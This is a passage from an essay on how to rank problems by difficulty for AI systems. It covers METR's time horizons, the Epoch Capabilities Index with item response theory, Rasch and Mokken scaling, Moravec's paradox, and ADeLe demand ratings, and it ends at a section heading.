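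Measured difficulty also depends on whose time is counted. On the problems both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula predicts a 92% success rate on Issue 11 using the maintainer time of 5 minutes, but 39% using the contractor time of 93 minutes. Contractors' times matched the models' results better. That seems reasonable, since a model also starts without experience of the project, although Kwa and colleagues observed that the two struggled for different reasons. Contractors were often unfamiliar with the tools, while the models could use the tools but had trouble finding their way around the larger codebase.

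METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts, so the length of a task that most people gave up on is based only on the few who finished. Kwa and colleagues think this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. When they fitted the same curve to the people instead of the models, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, though they had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider that figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

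When there is no usable measurement of how long a task takes people, an expert estimates the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks have estimated times, and estimates are most common among the longest tasks. In its January 2026 update of the suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The upper end of the scale therefore depends mostly on people's judgement.

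### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work, and that the people who set the times are a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues concede much of the first point. A program scores every task automatically, no task involves other people or AI agents, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes little unless the system changes it.

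To see whether this matters, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, limited resources, or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the system to guess a hidden function while limiting how many guesses it tested. So messiness adds difficulty that human time doesn't capture. But models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks over the years, and their progress on messy tasks didn't level off. This supports METR's estimate of the rate of progress more than its estimate of what a given model can do at work.

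OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's actual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Longer tasks were harder, as the scale predicts. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

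Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with METR's chart and concludes that the chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% point at roughly two or three hours, far below METR's estimates for leading models at the time. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and because its researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Still, those choices seem unlikely to explain all of the difference, and the result fits what METR found about messy tasks.

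Other domains differ even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to benchmarks that included mathematics, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR warns that much of this data is less reliable than its own. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but only about two minutes on computer use. Multiplying the human time for every computer-use task by 30 would raise that horizon to about an hour, but the factor of 30 would come from AI results, so the scale would no longer be based on human time alone.

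### Beyond 16 hours

A time horizon is most reliable when the suite contains many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind METR's original chart took contractors eight hours or less. If a model solves most of them, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and finding it requires extrapolating the fitted curve.

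Suppose a model solves 90% of two-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through these two points reaches 50% at about 19 hours. If the model solves 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at about 86 hours. In a group of 31 tasks, the difference between 70% and 80% is about three tasks.

Lee points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a published interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that task suite. The suite may rank two models correctly in that range, but it can't measure how far apart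 they are.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The warning about 16 hours concerned the older suite, so it doesn't directly apply to the new one. But measuring how long people take on such long tasks is expensive, and METR at least partly estimated the lengths of the new ones.

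Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A person can grade an argument in less than a week, so task length does not easily explain these failures.

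### Moravec's paradox

People can do nearly all of METR's tasks by typing. Kwa and colleagues chose these tasks partly because current models are relatively good with text. Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute, so it would rank among the easiest problems on a scale of human time.

Moravec's paradox, that intelligence tests are easier for machines than the perception and movement of a one-year-old, is the oldest objection to any ranking based on human difficulty. Reversing the human ranking would not answer it, because human difficulty seems to put some pairs of problems in the right order for machines and others in the wrong order. A one-hour programming task is harder than a one-minute one for both people and machines. But multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder for people than outlining each cat in a photograph, while computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s and the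 outlining only in the 2010s.

That comparison comes from Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, who tries to explain when the two orders differ. Moravec's own explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, and very little time to perfect abstract thought. Erdil thinks a skill must not only be old but also have been valuable for survival and reproduction throughout that time. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it brings little advantage while everyone else is bad at it, and computers exchange information far faster than people do.

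Erdil then argues that evolution must have improved the way the brain is built and learns. The genome holds only about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so each person learns the details during life. By his estimate, the brain performs about as many calculations per second as a single modern AI chip, and it learns from much less data than a large AI model. Where people still outperform machines at a skill, the most likely reason is that evolution found better methods for learning it.

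Erdil argues that people misjudge these skills because they judge difficulty by comparing themselves with others. Walking and seeing look easy because nearly everyone can do them, while chess and mathematics look hard because a few people are vastly better at them than the rest. But small differences between people may be a sign that natural selection has optimised a skill for a long time and brought everyone close to the same high level. Erdil's rule for ranking skills is that the larger the gap between an average person and the best performers after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the skill. He expected mathematics, the abstract parts of research, software engineering and novel writing to come early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to come late.

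In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox itself, pointing out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a sample of all tasks, with a rating of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, mostly those on which people and machines differ, and pay little attention to tasks that are easy or too hard for both.

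This selection can make human and AI difficulty look like opposites when they are unrelated. For example, 400 tasks could be split evenly into four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Human difficulty would then not predict AI difficulty, because AI would find half of the tasks easy whether people found them easy or hard. But if researchers ignored the first two groups, every remaining task that is easy for people would be hard for AI, and vice versa. Nobody knows the real proportions, and "all tasks" may not be a definite set that can be sampled.

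Narayanan's argument also weakens the opposing evidence from METR. METR found a strong relation between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, but it also used a selection of tasks, mostly text-based work with answers that a program can check. Neither Moravec's examples nor METR's tasks are enough to establish how closely difficulty for humans matches difficulty for AI across everything people do.

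Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of machine reasoning included programs from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks, which worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning in law or science needs common sense and knowledge of the world, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that evolution added late and machines find easy. He suggests that AI may instead be limited by the available knowledge and the lack of quick, accurate feedback. For example, a chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but there is no way to grade millions of legal arguments instantly.

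Progress in mathematics and programming fits both Erdil's explanation and Narayanan's, because both skills are recent in evolutionary terms, as Erdil's requires, and can be checked automatically, as Narayanan's requires. Skills that are recent but hard to check are more useful for comparing the two explanations. METR's November tests found models weak at two such skills, designing useful evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. This somewhat favours Narayanan's explanation, but two tasks are not much evidence, and Erdil also names a shortage of good training data as an obstacle for research work.

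### What people expect AI to find hard

Even if human time is an imperfect measure, people who use AI every day might learn to recognise which problems it can handle. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, first published as a working paper in 2023. They called the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can lie on opposite sides of it.

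In one experiment, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. Some had to develop an idea for a new shoe, from brainstorming to a marketing plan, in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% higher in quality. The other consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. About 84% of those without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the rate of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

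The researchers had designed the second problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The experiment shows that such problems exist in ordinary consulting work and that professionals may fail to notice them, but it can't show how common they are. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. Someone ranking problems for AI could place the brand problem above the shoe problem, but experienced consultants who could see both the problem and the model's answer often did not realise that it belonged there.

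Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested human expectations more directly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families problems of graded difficulty in addition, anagrams, geography, science and text reformatting, and asked people how hard they expected the problems to be. The models generally made more errors on problems that people considered harder, so human judgement was a useful guide to the order. But however easy the problems were, the larger and more heavily trained models still made some mistakes, and people could not be relied on to spot them. Those models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

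All of these models are now several generations old, so their error rates no longer describe current systems. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis includes much newer models and measures difficulty by the time a task takes a person instead of by expectation. It also finds that difficulty for people matches difficulty for AI well over the whole range but poorly among fairly easy tasks, where AI is hardly more reliable on a task that takes a person two minutes than on one that takes half an hour.

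## Estimating difficulty from test results

Educational testers usually estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right, without needing a theory of difficulty or timing anyone. They use a family of statistical models called *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The models allow for luck, so a strong system can fail an easy problem without refuting the scale.

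Difficulty estimates based on AI results can be tested, because a few estimated numbers have to account for many scores and may not fit them. They therefore differ from the circular definition that made the rising sea unfalsifiable, though the two may look alike.

### From scores to distances

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

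- C is the capability of an AI model.
- D is the difficulty of a benchmark, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models of similar capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With α = 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark scores 88% and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%. Conversely, if two models score 88% and 27% on this benchmark, their capabilities differ by 3 units.

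METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, where C is the logarithm of the horizon and D is the logarithm of the time a person takes to do the task. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, and it gives each AI model its own slope. In the ECI, difficulty is estimated from the scores, and each benchmark has its own slope.

Most pairs of models have never been run on the same set of benchmarks, so the method has to compare them through other models. For example, here are three invented models and two benchmarks, both with α = 1.

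| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not tested | 73% |

Q is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. P is level with the easy benchmark and R is 1 unit above the hard one, so R is 4 units above P, although they have no test in common. By the same formula, R should score about 98% on the easy benchmark, and P about 5% on the hard one. Without Q, nothing would connect the two benchmarks, and the results would not determine the distance between P and R.

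Real scores never agree this neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The fitting program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them all together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To make sure the benchmarks overlap, the paper excludes every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Relaxing this rule barely changed most estimates, but more models ended up with implausibly high or low ones.

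### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores alone can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predictions the same. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the units by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

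On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. The ratio of one gap between scores to another doesn't depend on the choice of zero and unit.

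Epoch AI has also replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. These are some results from its 2026 table.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
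| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. The intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so these figures give little reason to rank one above the other. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update refits everything jointly, so a model's value can also change without any new test of that model.

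### How well one number predicts

A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Because they had fitted the formula to those same scores, they also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

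Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. A separate test is needed to determine whether such misses call for a second dimension.

The method is weakest at the top of the scale, where it would be most useful for ranking problems that AI can't yet solve. With α = 1, a score of 1% puts a model 4.6 units below the benchmark and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 units below. One more success in a hundred attempts therefore moves the estimate by 0.7 units, compared with 0.04 units when the score rises from 50% to 51%. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are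 between 10% and 90%.

If no system has solved a problem, test results can't put an upper limit on its difficulty, because they would be the same whether the problem was very hard or impossible. Human working time and Kt have faults, but they can rate a problem before any AI solves it.

The ECI also ranks benchmarks rather than individual problems. Item response theory normally uses a pass or fail on each question, but those results aren't public for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used average scores. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even if every answer stayed the same.

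An average can also hide large differences between problems. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of α = 1. A model at 0 scores 95% on the easy half and 5% on the hard half, for a total of 50%. A model at 1 scores 98% and 12%, for a total of 55%. The benchmark appears to have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of only about 0.2, though none of its problems has either value.

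### When difficulty curves cross

Even if the formula were exactly right, so that one number per model determined every expected score, the problems might not have a single order of difficulty.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 0.5.

| Model's capability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 18% |
| −1/3 | 34% | 34% |
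| 1 | 88% | 50% |

A is harder for weak models and B is harder for strong ones. B has the higher D, but D is only the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the order can change at a different success rate. Scoring 80% takes a capability of 0.7 on A and 3.8 on B, so B is still harder. Scoring 20% takes −0.7 on A and only −1.8 on B, so A is harder.

In Epoch AI's index, for example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

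| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The two benchmarks are equally difficult only for models with an ECI near 145.

The order of difficulty of these two benchmarks reverses between a model at 140 and a model at 150, so the benchmarks have no fixed order, even on average. The models can still be ranked, because the one at 150 is expected to do better on both benchmarks. The reversal is therefore not evidence that capability has several dimensions. Such evidence would require one model to do better than another on one benchmark and worse on the other, by more than chance could explain.

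### Equal slopes, or no assumed curve

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a stricter model in 1960. In the *Rasch model*, every problem has the same slope, so the curves have the same shape and never cross. Suppose two problems have difficulties of 0 and 1, both with α = 1. A system at −2 solves the easier one 12% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time. A system at 1 solves them 73% and 50% of the time. For both systems, the odds of solving the easier problem are about 2.7 times the odds of solving the harder one. That ratio depends only on the two difficulties, so the problems have the same order of difficulty for every system.

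Under the Rasch model, if every system attempts every problem, the number of problems a system solves contains all the information its results provide about its capability. An extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so distances on the scale have a definite meaning.

A Rasch scale requires the problems on it to have about equal slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI can't both be on the same Rasch scale, because one slope is more than two and a half times the other. A tester could drop benchmarks until the remaining slopes were about equal, but the good fit would then be partly due to the selection, and the scale would cover fewer kinds of work.

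In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken dropped the logistic curve. *Mokken scaling* still assumes a single ability, and that results on different problems are independent once that ability is known. Beyond that, it requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The curve can be steep, shallow or irregular, and can differ from problem to problem. These assumptions are enough to rank systems by how many problems they solve, apart from luck, but not to rank the problems by difficulty, because their curves can cross, as those of benchmarks A and B do.

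Mokken's stricter version also requires that the curves don't cross. The problems then have the same order of difficulty for all systems, as in the Rasch model, but the distances between them are still undefined.

Testers who use Mokken's method look for bad problems with a *scalability coefficient*, H, which goes back to the psychologist Jane Loevinger. It counts how often a system solves the harder of two problems and fails the easier one:

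H = 1 − (observed errors / expected errors)

The expected number of errors is the number that would occur if results on the two problems were unrelated. Suppose 80 of 100 models solve an easy problem and 40 solve a hard one. If the results were unrelated, 20% of the 40 models that solve the hard one would fail the easy one, giving 8 errors. If only 2 of them fail it, H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. With 8 errors H is 0, and with none it is 1, as in a perfect Guttman scale.

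A problem's coefficient, H, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected errors, each added up over all the pairs that include the problem. Suppose the answer key has the wrong answer to a problem. Good models lose the point, and weaker ones sometimes gain it by happening to give the same wrong answer. In comparisons with three other problems, the expected errors might be 8, 6 and 10, a total of 24, while the observed errors are 9, 8 and 13, a total of 30. The problem's H is then 1 − 30/24 = −0.25. By convention, testers drop problems with an H below 0.3.

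A low H can mean that a question is faulty, or that it is sound but requires a different ability, such as reading a diagram. Dropping a sound question would make the scale look more one-dimensional than the work it is meant to cover. A high H can also be misleading, because if the models range from GPT-2 to the newest ones, nearly any question will produce few errors. A high H doesn't rule out crossing curves either, so testers check for those separately, for instance by comparing the order of the problems among weak systems with the order among strong ones.

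### Do the intervals mean anything?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds in its FAQ that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A 2026 essay argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. It accepts that the ECI puts models in roughly the right order, but rejects the claim that the scale is linear and objects to treating the distances between models as measurements.

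Part of the objection is that the distances between models depend on the assumed curve. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with α = 1. On the logistic curve, the first gap in capability is 2.0 units and the second is 1.9. If scores instead rose linearly with capability up to 100%, the gaps would be proportional to 38 and 10, so the second would be about a quarter of the first. The models' order is the same in both cases.

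The two curves fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The choice of curve affects the index less than in the example, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another. The essay acknowledges that a different curve would leave the overall picture much the same.

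A related puzzle is that more consistent results would give less information about how far apart the systems are. Perfectly consistent results would form a Guttman scale, which has no distances. A defender can reply that a success rate of 70% carries more information than a plain pass, but this is true only if the failures reflect how hard the problem is for that system. Failures caused by a badly run test or an ambiguous question would also change the distances.

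The more serious objection is that the measuring instrument changes along with what it measures. Benchmark designers pick problems that separate current models, since a test that everyone passes or everyone fails is of little use. Suppose the leading score on a new benchmark rises from 27% to 88% in a year. That is a gain of 3 units if the benchmark's slope is 1, and of 1.5 units if it is 2. The fit can distinguish these cases using the same models' scores on other benchmarks, but only if we assume that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, we can estimate only Mokken's order.

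This matters for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats the change as real. The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

But many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The essay's author calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. The two graphs may therefore agree about 2024 because they share a distortion. The author calls this evidence far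 from conclusive, because it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

The newer benchmarks may measure a different mixture of abilities, which could create a false acceleration because the formula has no term for it. Steeper slopes alone would not create one, because the formula corrects for them. Some of Ho and colleagues' own checks are also reasons for caution. When they ran their method on simulated data without any acceleration, it found one in 38% of cases on average. Their main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the sparse data from earlier years lowers the average rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

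In the earlier data, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.0, which surprised many people because the first had felt larger to many users. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. On the essay's view, there is less to explain, because equal distances on the index need not correspond to equal improvements in anything people notice.

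Time horizons have the same problem. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 720 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. One reader of the essay replied that the problem disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the trend is a straight line. The author answered that this doesn't settle whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

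Other readers defended the indices, arguing that very different tests agree with each other, as IQ tests do. The author accepts this as support for the order of the models. It doesn't support the distances between them, because two measures can rank every model identically and still differ on which advance was the largest. Another reader asked whether the shape of the curve matters much if every measure is improving anyway. It probably doesn't for many decisions, since someone deciding whether to prepare for more capable systems mainly needs to know that they are coming. But it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that progress is speeding up or levelling off.

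The essay's comparison with temperature suggests that a theory might eventually resolve the disagreement. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly about the size of a degree, and physicists eventually found a theory that settled the matter. The ECI and time horizons, however, follow curves of different shapes, and no theory of intelligence yet explains which of them, if either, has even intervals.

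Even a perfect Rasch scale would not fill that gap. Its unit would be a fixed change in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and the benchmark scores can't show how much that change matters in mathematics or software engineering.

### Conclusions that need only an order

A simple way to check a claim about AI progress is to ask whether it would still hold if some parts of the scale were stretched and others shrunk, keeping the models in the same order. The claim that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-4, as far as these benchmarks measure capability, would still hold. The top of GPT-4's interval is 130 and the bottom of Fable 5's is 159, so stretching the scale can't reverse them.

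Claims about time lags also pass, because calendar dates already have proper intervals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 about eleven and a half months after GPT-4 came out. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the lag is uncertain, but not because of the shape of the scale. Claims about which company led in a given month, or how long an openly available model took to catch up with a closed one, pass for the same reason.

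Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in units of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini is halfway between the two models. This claim fails the test, because if the scale were stretched unevenly, o1-mini would still be between them but not necessarily halfway. The claim that the rate of progress doubled in 2024 fails for the same reason. If the scale were compressed above the level that models had reached by April 2024, the rates before and after that date could be equal.

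One can argue for an acceleration without trusting the scale's intervals by using quantities that have their own units, such as the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks or the number of months between a model's release and the first cheaper model to match it. Each of these covers less than general capability, but a fall in cost from $100 to $10 is a tenfold drop regardless of how intelligence is scaled.

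## Rating what each problem demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) gives each problem a list of *demand levels*, each rating how much the problem requires of one ability or one kind of knowledge. By contrast, METR gives each task a single length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark a single difficulty. An ADeLe rater needs only the text of a problem, so the method can rate problems that no model has attempted. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on 15 language models, and a revised version (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature*.

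### Eighteen scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | everyday life, applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences |
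| Other sources of difficulty | atypicality, volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the problem is to have already appeared online, in textbooks or in tests, where a model might have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the problem. Ten simple additions have a higher volume than one and offer more chances for error, but they require the same level of quantitative reasoning because the arithmetic is no harder. A separate figure, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

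Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example tasks for each level. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

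Zhou and colleagues made a 4 on one scale comparable with a 4 on another by using the rule of thumb that about one person in 10 should be able to solve a level 2 problem, one in 100 a level 3 problem, and one in 1,000 a level 4 problem. They took these proportions from education statistics for the knowledge scales, then extended them to the other scales. The scales therefore still measure difficulty for people, but each measures a different part of it.

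They also describe the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice level 2. This is hard to accept. Going from one person in 10 to one in 1,000 is a large step, but it doesn't follow from the rule that the difficulty doubles for a language model.

### Ratings by a language model

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the problems. For each scale, it received the rubric and the problem, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave each of the 16,108 problems 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944, far more than people could have produced at reasonable cost.

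Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 ratings, with three people rating each item. They discussed cases where their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce, GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.83 among the people themselves before the discussion. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their designers do, though outside raters would have been a stricter test. Only the models' results can show whether the levels are related to what is difficult for AI.

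The preprint gives the full ratings of five questions. The table shows how three of them rate on four of the 18 scales: a question about a population, one about a Baron Todd, and a medical calculation for a 58-year-old man.

| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
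| Applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |

No question in this table is at least as demanding as another on every scale. The medical calculation is plainly harder than the population question, whose highest rating on any scale is 2, but the population question requires a little everyday knowledge and the medical one requires none, so even this pair can't be ranked by that standard. With 18 scales, such exceptions will be common. Ranking problems by their demand levels therefore requires a rule for how much each demand counts.

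### From ratings to abilities

The 16,108 questions come from 20 benchmarks, which include law school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and reasoning about dates. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o judged wrong, subjective or unclear, and those on which two AI graders disagreed about whether an answer was correct. They then ran the 15 OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek models on the rest.

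Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each scale by fitting a curve like METR's, with demand level in place of human time. For natural sciences, for example, they take the questions that demand level 3 in natural sciences and no more than level 3 in anything else, and calculate the share that the model solves. They do the same at the other levels and fit a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve reaches 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this gave a natural-science ability of 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

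The model solved 62% of those questions. If a tester added 500 copies of each level 5 question, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, this ability measure doesn't depend on other models' answers, and it changes only if the questions or their ratings change.

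### One question worked through

The simplest way to get from ratings to a prediction is to compare the model's ability with the problem's demand on each scale, then average the results. Zhou and colleagues use this formula:

S = ((σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19)^(1/r)

- S is the predicted chance of success.
- a is the model's ability on a scale and d is the problem's demand on it.
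- σ is the logistic function, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- g is the chance of guessing correctly.
- r sets the type of average. With r = 1 it is the ordinary one, and lower values of r give more weight to the scales on which the model is weakest. The best results came from r = 0.25.

Take the medical calculation and an invented model with an ability of 4 on every scale.

| Demand level | Scales at this level | σ(4 − d) |
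|---|---|---|
| 0 | abstraction, other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences | 98% |
| 1 | verbal expression, knowing what one knows | 95% |
| 2 | attention, relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 88% |
| 3 | verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 73% |
| 4 | natural sciences | 50% |
| 5 | applied sciences, which include medicine | 27% |

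If a guess can't be right, the formula predicts a 66% chance of success. This seems too high for a question whose medical demands are a full level above the model's ability. The average is high because the question demands nothing on five of the scales, and the formula counts each of these as a near-certain success.

Other rules give very different answers. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the chance of success is 27%. If the model must meet all 18 demands and its chances of meeting each are independent, they multiply to about 2%. The ratings and model are the same in all three cases, so a demand profile doesn't yield a probability until someone decides how the demands combine. The formula may still be useful for ranking problems from likely to unlikely successes, which is mainly how Zhou and colleagues judge it.

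### Predicting success on new problems

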